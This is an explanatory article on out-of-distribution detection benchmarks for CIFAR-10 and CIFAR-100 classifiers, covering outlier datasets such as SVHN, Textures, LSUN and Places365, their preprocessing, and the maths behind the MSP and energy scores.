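# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks on CIFAR: outlier datasets, metrics and averaged scores

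## What the benchmark tests and where it came from

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, at test time, inputs of a kind absent from a machine-learning model's training data. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the model is an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. The classifier's own test images are the in-distribution (ID) data. Researchers mix them with images from another dataset, such as photographs of house numbers or textured surfaces, which serve as the OOD data, or outliers. They then measure how well a number computed from the classifier separates the two groups. There is no official suite, and papers differ in their outliers, their networks and how they count errors, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

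### Why a classifier needs a warning

A classifier for ten classes ends in ten raw numbers, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With $K$ classes and logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}.$$

These probabilities always add up to one, and none of them stands for "something else". A CIFAR-10 classifier given a picture of a house number therefore divides all of the probability among airplane, bird, truck and the other seven classes.

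This would do little harm if the shares were roughly even, at 10% each, but they usually are not. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential in the formula, which turns a modest lead among the logits into a large lead among the probabilities. If nine of the ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 2, the tenth class gets 45%; if the tenth logit is 5, it gets 94%, and at 8 it gets 99.7%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received 91% on average. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, deliberately searched for such failures. Using evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent, they produced images that no human could recognise but that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99%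 confidence.

Part of the explanation is geometric. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and for almost every direction these rates differ between classes. The gap between the largest logit and the rest therefore grows without limit, and the top probability tends to 100%.

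The theorem does not strictly cover real images, because their pixel values are bounded. To make a CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident on random noise, Hein and colleagues had to multiply the pixel values by a median factor of 8.1, which no longer gives a valid image. Their results on ordinary images are more relevant to the benchmark. A CIFAR-10 network's average confidence in its top class was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on the house numbers of the SVHN dataset and 76% on CIFAR-100 images. The network was therefore more confident on digits, which do not resemble any animal or vehicle, than on photographs of other objects.

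In use, a wrong answer of this kind looks like any other answer. Hein and colleagues point out that, with a warning, a self-driving car could fall back on other sensors and a medical diagnosis system could pass the case to a doctor. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, object to training the network on unfamiliar inputs too, because there are infinitely many of them. Getting the warning from the existing classifier would take less work. The averages above suggest that this is possible, since 80% is high but still lower than 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel built their method on this gap. The top probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself, but it tends to be lower for outliers than for familiar images.

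### The task and one run of it

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and the same numbers of training and test images, but it has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, with only 500 training images per class. Krizhevsky made both sets with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, using images from a larger web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-100 is much harder to classify. Liang and colleagues trained networks that misclassified 4% to 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 20% to 22% of the CIFAR-100 test images.

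Whether an image counts as an outlier depends on whether the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. A photograph of a mountain is out-of-distribution for CIFAR-10 but in-distribution for CIFAR-100, which has a mountain class. Similarly, CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, which Krizhevsky's notes exclude from both the "automobile" and "truck" classes in CIFAR-10.

Liang and colleagues define the task in terms of distributions. An image is drawn from a mixture of the training distribution and another distribution, and the detector must decide which one it came from. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier's usual prediction stands. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared testing protocol, instead defines an outlier as an image whose true class is not among the training classes. A blurry photograph of a dog is therefore not an outlier if dogs are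 a training class. The formal definition requires nearly all of the outlier distribution to lie where the training distribution has almost no probability. Zhang and colleagues derive from this the goal of minimising the proportion of outliers among the inputs a detector accepts. A detector could technically meet that goal by accepting only a few images that are very unlikely to be outliers, which is one reason to prefer measures that also count the familiar images it rejects. Zhang and colleagues report standard measures of this kind.

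An image can differ from the training images in its class, in low-level properties such as colour and texture, or in both. When a benchmark takes its outliers from another dataset, these differences usually occur together. A house number, for example, differs from a CIFAR-10 image in both ways, so a detector that separates the two datasets may be responding to either difference.

Every method in this literature computes a single detection score for each image and compares that score with a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. The detector flags an image as an outlier when its MSP falls below the threshold.

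1. Train a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in the ordinary way, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Pass the CIFAR-10 test images through it and record the score of each.
3. Do the same with test images from SVHN.
4. Compare the two lists of scores. One common way is to set the threshold so that 95% of the CIFAR-10 images pass, and to count how many SVHN images pass with them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other outlier datasets and average the results.

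In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested a type of network called WideResNet. With MSP as the score, 48% of the SVHN images passed as CIFAR-10. The figure was 31% for patches cut from scene photographs and 59% for Places365, which also consists of scenes. The average over six outlier sets was 51%. Replacing MSP with the energy score, which uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them, lowered the average to 33% on the same network.

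In one example from their paper, the network gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an SVHN image. Both predictions look certain, but only the order of the scores matters for the benchmark, and the SVHN image scores lower. Whether a threshold could use so small a difference depends on the scores of the thousands of other images.

### From the first baseline to OpenOOD

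*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name "out-of-distribution detection" and the idea of reusing existing datasets as outliers. Earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted a standard set of tasks that others could try to beat, and they included text and speech as well as images.

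In their CIFAR experiment, they trained a wide residual network on each dataset and tested it on only two kinds of outlier: photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 types of scene, and Gaussian noise. They did not use SVHN, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, now lists as a common pairing with CIFAR-10. They reported AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random ID image as more familiar than a random outlier. Guessing gives 50%. MSP reached 95% against SUN and 97% against noise with the CIFAR-10 network, and 91% and 88% with the CIFAR-100 network. The CIFAR-100 network's mean top probability was 77% on noise but only 56% on SUN scenes.

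These results are hard to compare with later ones because Hendrycks and Gimpel say in one place that they counted only correctly classified CIFAR images as in-distribution, and in another that they used all test images. The reported proportions suggest that they left out the misclassified images. CIFAR images make up 49% of the mixture with noise for CIFAR-10 but 43% for CIFAR-100, although both test sets contain 10,000 images. Misclassified images tend to get low probabilities, so removing them makes detection easier, especially on CIFAR-100, where there are more of them.

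Liang and colleagues introduced many of the outlier datasets still in use. They took two collections of larger images, Tiny ImageNet (objects) and LSUN (scenes), and made two versions of each at CIFAR's size of 32×32 pixels, one by cropping patches and the other by shrinking whole images. They also used iSUN, another set of scenes, and two kinds of noise. Their method, ODIN, rescales the logits and alters each image slightly before scoring it. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it cut the proportion of Tiny ImageNet patches mistaken for CIFAR-10 images from 34.7% to 4.3%. Detection was much harder on CIFAR-100. With plain MSP and the same type of network, between 68% and 85% of the natural outliers were mistaken for CIFAR-100 images, compared with 34% to 41% for CIFAR-10.

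Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 images held out from it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did not do this, because in practice nobody knows in advance what the anomalies will be. They also tested on eight outlier sets for each CIFAR dataset, about twice as many as most earlier papers, and added SVHN, Textures and Places365. Their method trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large pool of other images, kept separate from the test outliers.

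The wider list showed how much a detector's results could depend on the outlier dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues counted errors the other way round, as the proportion of CIFAR-10 images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. For MSP, this proportion was 14% with Gaussian noise and 48% with noise in which every pixel value is either −1 or 1.

Liu and colleagues combined the two lists in 2020. They kept three datasets from Liang and colleagues and three from Hendrycks and colleagues, and left out the noise and the other CIFAR dataset. They called the six "common benchmarks". Later papers used the same six and, like Liu and colleagues, put the average in the last column or row.

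Two years later Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *OpenOOD*, tried to make the comparisons consistent. They complained that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, that image preprocessing differed between papers, and that scores on some benchmarks were above 99%, where further gains meant nothing. They reimplemented 35 methods in one codebase and divided the outliers into near-OOD images, which show other objects, and far-OOD images, such as digits, textures and scenes. They ran each method only once because they lacked computing power.

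In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues fixed several weaknesses of the earlier version. They trained each CIFAR network three times and, for choosing a method's settings, set aside outliers that share no classes with the test outliers. They also replaced Fashion-MNIST with SVHN in the far-OOD group, so far-OOD averages from the two versions are not interchangeable.

| Work | Outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier | Network |
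|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | SUN; Gaussian noise | Wide ResNet |
| Liang and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, each cropped and resized; iSUN; Gaussian and uniform noise | DenseNet, Wide ResNet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN, CIFAR-100; two kinds of noise; synthetic blobs | Wide ResNet |
| Liu and colleagues | Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize, iSUN | Wide ResNet |
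| Yang and colleagues | Near: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet. Far: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Near: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet. Far: MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |

Zhang and colleagues charted the test sets of more than 100 recent conference papers and found no consistent pattern. Papers still use different sets despite their protocol. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adopts the OpenOOD groups as the standard. *Catalyst* (2026), another detection method, uses the six sets of Liu and colleagues and calls them common. *TASTE* (2026) cites "standard practice" for using SVHN, LSUN, iSUN, Textures and Places365, while *TSRE* (2025) tests its CIFAR-100 network on four sets that include neither SVHN nor Places365. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (November 2026) still follows the first OpenOOD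 list, giving Fashion-MNIST as a far outlier for CIFAR-10 and leaving SVHN out of the far group.

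## The outlier datasets and how they are prepared

The outlier datasets were created for other computer vision tasks, namely recognising handwriting, describing surfaces in words and sorting photographs by scene, with image sizes and colours to suit. A CIFAR network accepts only 32×32-pixel images with three colour channels, so most outlier images need converting. Conversion methods can differ, so two papers that name the same dataset may have tested their networks on quite different images.

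### Digits, clothes, textures and scenes

MNIST consists of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, white on a black background. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) introduced it in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* to compare methods of reading handwriting. Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021) used all 10,000 test images as outliers for CIFAR networks in *MOOD*. In the ODIN paper, Liang and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier on MNIST and used other collections of written characters as outliers.

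Fashion-MNIST has the same format and number of test images as MNIST. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made it from an online shop's product photographs, as a harder replacement for MNIST that researchers could use without changing their code. Its ten classes include trousers, coats, sandals and bags. Neither CIFAR dataset has a class for clothing, so the images are outliers for both. The first version of OpenOOD placed them in the far-OOD group, and a pale grey shoe on a black background does look very unlike a CIFAR photograph. One could also argue for calling them near-OOD, since they show objects.

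SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits that Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) cropped from Google Street View photographs to give digit-recognition systems a harder problem than MNIST. Each image is centred on one digit, though neighbouring digits often show at the sides. The images are already 32×32 and in colour, so they need no resizing or colour conversion. Hendrycks and colleagues report 26,032 test images. Lin and colleagues list only 10,000, although they say they used the whole test split of every dataset, so either they used a subset or the figure is a mistake.

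Textures (the Describable Textures Dataset) comes from *Describing Textures in the Wild* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2014). It was designed to teach computers the words people use for surfaces. It has 47 categories, such as "striped", "bubbly" and "cracked", with 120 colour images in each, or 5,640 in all. Lin and colleagues report the same total, so they used the entire dataset, including the two thirds meant for training and validation. This is not a problem here, because a CIFAR network has not trained on any of these images.

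The original texture images measure roughly 300 to 640 pixels a side. Resizing them to 32 pixels a side shrinks them by a factor of ten to twenty, which blends a fine weave into a flat colour. The network therefore receives mostly coarse patterns and patches of colour.

LSUN (Large-scale Scene Understanding) is a collection of millions of scene photographs that Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) built to train scene classifiers. They combined human and automatic labelling to reach that scale. The test set has 10,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms, kitchens, bridges and towers. Researchers in this area mainly use two 32×32 versions made by Liang and colleagues, LSUN-Crop and LSUN-Resize.

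### Sets that often join the list

iSUN has 8,925 scene photographs taken from the larger SUN collection. Xu, Ehinger and colleagues (2015) put it together for *TurkerGaze*, a study that used webcams to record where people look in a picture. Liang and colleagues took all 8,925 images and shrank them to 32×32.

Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Lin and colleagues tested on 328,500 of them, more than thirty times as many images as they used from any other outlier dataset. Some of the photographs contain objects from CIFAR classes, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from their version.

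Tiny ImageNet contains 64×64-pixel images of everyday objects and animals in 200 classes. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, its makers cropped the source photographs around the labelled object, so it is always in view. A 32×32 patch cut from such an image covers only a quarter of its area and can leave out most of the object.

When one CIFAR dataset is the training set, the other can serve as the outlier set without any change of size or colour. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a format and came from the same web collection, so a detector has to separate them mainly by what the pictures show. Liang and colleagues also split a single dataset, training a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and using the other 20 as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, ODIN accepted 81% of the outliers, compared with 23% for cropped Tiny ImageNet patches.

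Synthetic noise images contain no objects or scenes. For uniform noise, Liang and colleagues drew each colour value at random between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise, they drew each value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clipped it to the range from 0 to 1. About 31% of the draws fall below 0 and another 31% above 1, so clipping sets about 62% of the values to 0 or 1. The images therefore consist largely of saturated coloured dots.

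Hendrycks and colleagues tested on two kinds of noise and on "blobs", which are computer-generated shapeless forms with sharp edges. They used uniform noise only to choose settings.

The difficulty of detecting noise, seemingly the easiest case, depends on the network. With plain MSP, Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 DenseNet misclassified 12% of the Gaussian noise images as in-distribution, while their CIFAR-100 DenseNet misclassified 95%.

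The table below lists the sizes. Its last column comes from Lin and colleagues, whose method stops processing simple images partway through the network to save computation. To measure simplicity, they compressed each 32×32 image as a PNG file and counted the bytes. An uncompressed image takes 3,072 bytes.

| Dataset | Original images | Test images | Way to 32×32 | Mean PNG size in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
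| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10,000 | Add a border, extend to three channels | 456 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10,000 | Add a border, extend to three channels | 917 |
| LSUN-Crop | Large colour photographs | 10,000 | Cut out a random patch | 1,498 |
| SVHN | 32×32, colour | 26,032 | None needed | 1,736 |
| Textures | About 300 to 640 pixels a side, colour | 5,640 | Shrink, cut out the centre | 2,165 |
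| CIFAR-100 | 32×32, colour | 10,000 | None needed | 2,247 |
| Places365 | Large colour photographs | 328,500 | Shrink, cut out the centre | 2,255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10,000 | None needed | 2,271 |
| iSUN | Large colour photographs | 8,925 | Shrink | 2,690 |
| LSUN-Resize | Large colour photographs | 10,000 | Shrink the whole image | 2,695 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 10,000 | Cut out a random patch, or shrink | not measured |

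CIFAR-10 is near the complex end of this list. MNIST takes a fifth as many bytes, while iSUN and LSUN-Resize take nearly 20% more.

### Making the images fit

Lin and colleagues converted the greyscale sets by adding a two-pixel border on every side, which takes the images from 28 pixels to 32, and then extending the single channel to three. The usual way to extend the channel is to copy the grey values into red, green and blue, so the picture still looks grey. Enlarging the image to 32 pixels instead of padding it would make the digit fill slightly more of the frame and its strokes thicker and softer.

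The larger photographs were shrunk until their shorter side measured 32 pixels, then cropped to the central square. A 640×480 photograph becomes about 43×32, and the crop then removes about a quarter of its width. Squeezing the whole photograph into a square instead would keep the edges of the scene but distort its shapes.

The last step is normalisation. Before training, CIFAR users usually compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each colour channel over the training images and replace every pixel value $x$ with

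$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Lin and colleagues normalised every outlier image with the mean and standard deviation of the in-distribution dataset. The red channel of CIFAR-10, for example, has a mean of about 0.49 and a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a black pixel becomes roughly −2 and a white one roughly +2. Using the in-distribution values is the right choice because a detector in use has to process all images the same way, without information about their source. Normalising MNIST with its own mean would also hide that its images are mostly black, which is one of the clearest signs that they are out of distribution.

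The order of padding and normalisation also affects the image. A border of zeros added before normalisation is black and blends into the background of an MNIST digit. If the border is added afterwards, zero represents the average CIFAR colour, so the digit has a mid-grey frame. A paper that reports only "MNIST, 32×32" doesn't specify which order was used.

### LSUN-Crop and LSUN-Resize

Liang and colleagues made both versions from the 10,000 LSUN test images. They cut one random 32×32 patch out of each image for LSUN-Crop and shrank each whole image to 32×32 for LSUN-Resize. The shorter side of an LSUN photograph is 256 pixels as distributed, so a patch covers at most one sixty-fourth of the picture and may show a piece of wall, the edge of a window or some sky. The resized image still shows the entire bedroom or bridge.

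Liang and colleagues measured how far each set is from CIFAR-100 with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity $k$ between two images $x$ and $x'$,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ more. Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. For two sets of images $V$ and $W$, the squared discrepancy is in essence

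$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(v, v')} + \overline{k(w, w')} - 2\,\overline{k(v, w)},$$

where each bar stands for an average over pairs of images. The first two terms measure how alike the images are within each set, and the third how alike they are across the two. If the sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel apart from sampling error.

LSUN-Crop was the most distant, followed by cropped Tiny ImageNet, LSUN-Resize, iSUN, resized Tiny ImageNet and held-out CIFAR-100 classes. Liang and colleagues say the cropped datasets are more distant because a patch contains only local detail, while a shrunken image keeps an overall composition, as CIFAR images do. They also found that detection tended to be harder at smaller distances.

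*MOOD* reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-100, using the energy score and a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images. This threshold also accepted 28% of the LSUN-Crop images and 78% of the LSUN-Resize images. Both sets come from the same photographs, so a paper that reports a result on "LSUN" without naming the version omits important information.

The order can also reverse. With plain MSP, Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 DenseNet wrongly accepted 39% of LSUN-Crop images as in-distribution, but only 34% of LSUN-Resize images. Which version is harder therefore depends on the network and the training data as well as the images.

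Places365, iSUN and LSUN-Resize all consist of shrunken scene photographs. In the table, Places365 images compress to about the same size as CIFAR-10 images, while those from the other two are over 400 bytes larger. Subject matter is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The shrinking method is a more likely explanation, since it left artefacts in the older files.

Many later papers probably reused those files. The ODIN code page, in a copy at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, offers LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and iSUN as ready-made downloads. Liu and colleagues also link to LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN on their code page. Using the same finished images makes results easier to compare, but any flaw in the preparation affects every paper that uses them. Lin and colleagues describe the same shrinking and cropping for iSUN as for Places365. If they started from a finished 32×32 file,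 those steps would have changed nothing, which would explain why their iSUN images compress so much like LSUN-Resize.

### How many outliers a test uses

Papers differ in how many images they take from each outlier dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five in-distribution images. CIFAR has 10,000 test images, so this comes to 2,000 from each outlier set, whatever its size. Liu and colleagues built on the Hendrycks code and may have kept the ratio. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) used the entire test split of every set it added to the usual ones.

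For the share of outliers that pass a fixed threshold, the number of images affects only the precision of the estimate. If half of the outliers pass, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 images, 0.5 points with 10,000, and below 0.1 with the 328,500 Places365 images. A sample of 2,000 is enough to separate methods that differ by ten points, but not methods that differ by one. In contrast, the value of AUPR itself changes with the ratio of outliers to familiar images.

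Some protocols also hold images back. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes to choose each method's settings, which leaves 9,000 CIFAR images for testing. They also dropped 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR. Their Tiny ImageNet set therefore differs from that of Liang and colleagues, regardless of how either was resized.

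### Who uses which combination

The next table lists the outlier datasets that several papers use for a CIFAR-10 classifier. "Both" means the cropped and resized versions. The papers *Catalyst* and *TASTE* are from 2026.

| Work | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | Textures | LSUN | iSUN | Places365 | Tiny ImageNet | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | – | – | – | – | both | yes | – | both | Gaussian and uniform noise |
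| Hendrycks and colleagues | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | CIFAR-100, two kinds of noise, blobs |
| Liu and colleagues | – | – | yes | yes | both | yes | yes | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | both | yes | yes | – | K-MNIST, STL10 |
| Haroush and colleagues, main results | – | – | yes | – | resized | – | – | resized | – |
| Haroush and colleagues, longer list | yes | yes | yes | yes | both | – | yes | both | CIFAR-100, K-MNIST, three sets of drawings and graphics, noise |
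| Zhang and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | CIFAR-100 |
| *Catalyst* | – | – | yes | yes | both | yes | yes | – | – |
| *TASTE* | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |

SVHN is in every row but the first, and Textures and Places365 are nearly as common. The three oldest lists don't include MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Liu and colleagues and both 2026 papers include LSUN and iSUN, but Zhang and colleagues leave them out, so the two traditions share only SVHN, Textures and Places365.

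Two of the less common outlier datasets are K-MNIST, which contains cursive Japanese characters in MNIST's format, and STL10, which contains photographs of objects. Nine of STL10's ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, which makes it a strange choice of outlier dataset. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the detector using the energy score classified 85% of STL10 images as belonging to CIFAR-10, which was arguably correct for most of them.

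Haroush and colleagues took their shorter list from earlier work by Lee and colleagues (2018) and described it as an accepted benchmark. They label the scene dataset in this list only "LSUN", but the results for it match those for the resized version in their longer table.

The two lists used by Haroush and colleagues show how much the choice of outliers can matter. Their method combines evidence from all layers of a network. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images, it detected 98% of the LSUN images, while MSP detected 15%. When the outliers were CIFAR-10 images, which are only in the longer list, it detected 6% and MSP detected 18%. Nothing in the main results suggests that MSP could ever do better, and an average over either list would hide this reversal. Haroush and colleagues report the weakness and conclude that no detector is best on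 every kind of outlier.

Such differences are normal in this field, judging by Zhang and colleagues' review of more than 100 papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV). For each paper, they drew a box with one column per in-distribution dataset and a coloured block for every outlier dataset tested against it. The colours vary from box to box, which shows that the field has no standard suite of outlier datasets. They conclude that these differences make it very difficult to compare methods directly.

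The review includes papers on open-set recognition, which has essentially the same aim as OOD detection but usually takes its unknown classes from the same dataset as the known ones. Zhang and colleagues found the test settings there more consistent, though limited to small datasets. They also marked several papers whose outlier data they considered unrealistic or faulty. The chart also covers in-distribution datasets other than CIFAR, so it does not measure how consistent the CIFAR papers are with one another. Still, the table above gives little reason to think they are more consistent, and Zhang and colleagues found that the inconsistency persisted after the first version of OpenOOD offered a common list.

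## How the competing scores are computed

A benchmark result depends on the detection score as well as the outliers. Most scores that researchers compare on CIFAR are post-hoc, which means they use a trained classifier without changing its weights. MSP, energy, ODIN and the maximum logit start from the logits. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours usually start from the features in the layer before the logits. Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning instead train the network further so that a simple score works better.

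### MSP and energy from the same logits

MSP is the largest softmax probability. If $f_{\max}(x)$ is the largest logit for image $x$, then

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \frac{e^{f_{\max}(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that uses all the probabilities by measuring their distance from an even split. Its results were highly correlated with those of MSP, so they kept the simpler score.

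The energy score uses only the denominator of the fraction. Liu and colleagues define it as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature, normally 1. The name comes from physics, where the same expression gives the free energy of a system whose possible states have energies $-f_i$. Large logits make the sum large and the energy low, so low energy suggests an ID image. Many papers flip the sign and report negative energy, so that a higher score means "more familiar", as it does for MSP.

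With $T = 1$, taking the logarithm of MSP connects the two scores:

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = f_{\max}(x) - \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)} = E(x) + f_{\max}(x).$$

Adding the same number $c$ to every logit raises the largest logit by $c$, lowers the energy by $c$, and leaves MSP unchanged. MSP therefore depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level.

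If a three-class classifier gives two images the logits (10, 2, 1) and (6, −2, −3), the logits differ by 4 in every position. Both images therefore have an MSP of 0.9995, and a detector using MSP could not distinguish them. Their energies are about −10.0 and −6.0, so a detector using energy would score the image with the larger logits as much more in-distribution.

MSP and energy can also rank the same two images differently. Logits of (9, 9, 1) give an MSP of 0.50 and an energy of −9.69, while (8, 0, 0) gives an MSP of 0.999 and an energy of −8.00. MSP therefore ranks the second image as more in-distribution, while energy ranks the first as more in-distribution. If the first image shows a vehicle somewhere between a car and a truck, energy has the better order, since the image is hard to classify but still resembles the training data. But an outlier that shares features with two classes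 would also get a low energy.

Rearranging the equation gives $-E(x) = f_{\max}(x) - \log \text{MSP}(x)$. So for a given largest logit, negative energy is higher, marking the image as more familiar, when the classifier is less confident of its class. Because MSP cannot fall below $1/K$, the second term adds at most $\log K$ to the negative energy, or about 2.3 with ten classes.

### Why the largest logit might matter

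Liu and colleagues argue from the same equation that MSP is a biased score. Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit than outliers. Either quantity could help separate the two groups, but $\log \text{MSP}$ is the sum of both, so the lower energy largely offsets the higher logit.

Their example is the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair mentioned earlier, with MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 and energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The equation puts the largest logits at about 11.19 and 7.10. Adding these to the energies leaves roughly 0 and −0.01, so the gap between the two images shrinks from about 4 to about 0.01. Nearly all of the energy gap here comes from the largest of the ten logits.

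Softmax cancels the overall level of the logits, but this only does harm if that level differs between familiar images and outliers. On average it did in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, where energy let through fewer outliers than MSP at the 95% threshold. Their AUROC results are less clear, because MSP did better on Textures (88.5% against 85.2%) and slightly better on SVHN (91.9% against 91.0%), the source of their example.

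### Does low energy mean high density?

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer energy. An ideal detector would know the density $p(x)$ of the training distribution, which is high around images like the training images and low elsewhere. In an energy-based model, a standard kind of statistical model, density and energy are related by

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. Since $Z$ is the same for every image, ranking images by energy is equivalent to ranking them by $p(x)$. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Later work repeats the claim, for example *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022).

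The weakness is that this equation *defines* a density from the logits, and one could turn almost any function of an image into a density in the same way. A master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), states more carefully that MSP is not aligned with the marginal density "of the model". Whether that density resembles the actual distribution of CIFAR images depends on what the network learned.

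Ordinary classifier training does little to ensure this. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of class $y$ is

$$-\log p_y(x) = -f_y(x) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}.$$

Adding $c$ to every logit changes the two terms of the loss by $-c$ and $+c$, so the loss stays the same. For an image of the first class, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (6, −2, −3) therefore give the same loss. But their energies differ by 4, so an image with the first set of logits would have $e^4$, or about 55, times the density of an image with the second.

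Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, state this objection as a theorem. Adding any function $\log \phi(x)$ of the image to all of a classifier's logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The energy then corresponds to $-\log[p(x)\phi(x)]$, and the classifier's training gives no reason for $\phi$ to be constant. Yixuan Li also co-wrote the paper that proposed the energy score.

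Liu and colleagues' second argument, that training lowers the energy of familiar images, is partly right. If a training step could change the logits directly, it would raise the correct logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lower every other logit in proportion to its probability. These changes add up to zero, so the average logit would stay the same. The energy would still fall whenever the correct class already had more than half of the probability, as it does for most training images late in training. This does not show that the energy of unfamiliar images stays high, because the loss is not computed on them.

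The calculation suggests why energy can work without measuring density. If the average logit stays roughly constant, a high top logit indicates strong evidence for some class. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID images and outliers often have similar average logits, but ID images have a higher top logit and lower remaining ones. On this view, energy is a useful rule of thumb for the strength of the evidence, and its success on a benchmark does not prove the density argument.

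According to *TriScore* (2026), some classes receive systematically larger logits on ID data even when the evidence for them is no stronger. An outlier that the network assigns to such a class would look more like ID data than it should. *TriScore* proposes subtracting each class's average logit, measured on ID images, before computing the energy.

Burapacheep and Li also change the training, scaling each feature vector to length 1 and modeling each class as a cluster around one direction on the resulting sphere. Under that model, the log of the summed exponentials equals the log density of the features, up to scaling and a constant. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, their method wrongly accepted 45% of far-OOD images on average, compared with 59% for energy on an ordinarily trained network. It did slightly worse on near-OOD images, accepting 62% compared with 59% for energy. The two networks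 had different losses and training lengths, so the far-OOD gain may not come from the better-founded density. The near-OOD result suggests that a sound density interpretation is not enough for the hardest cases.

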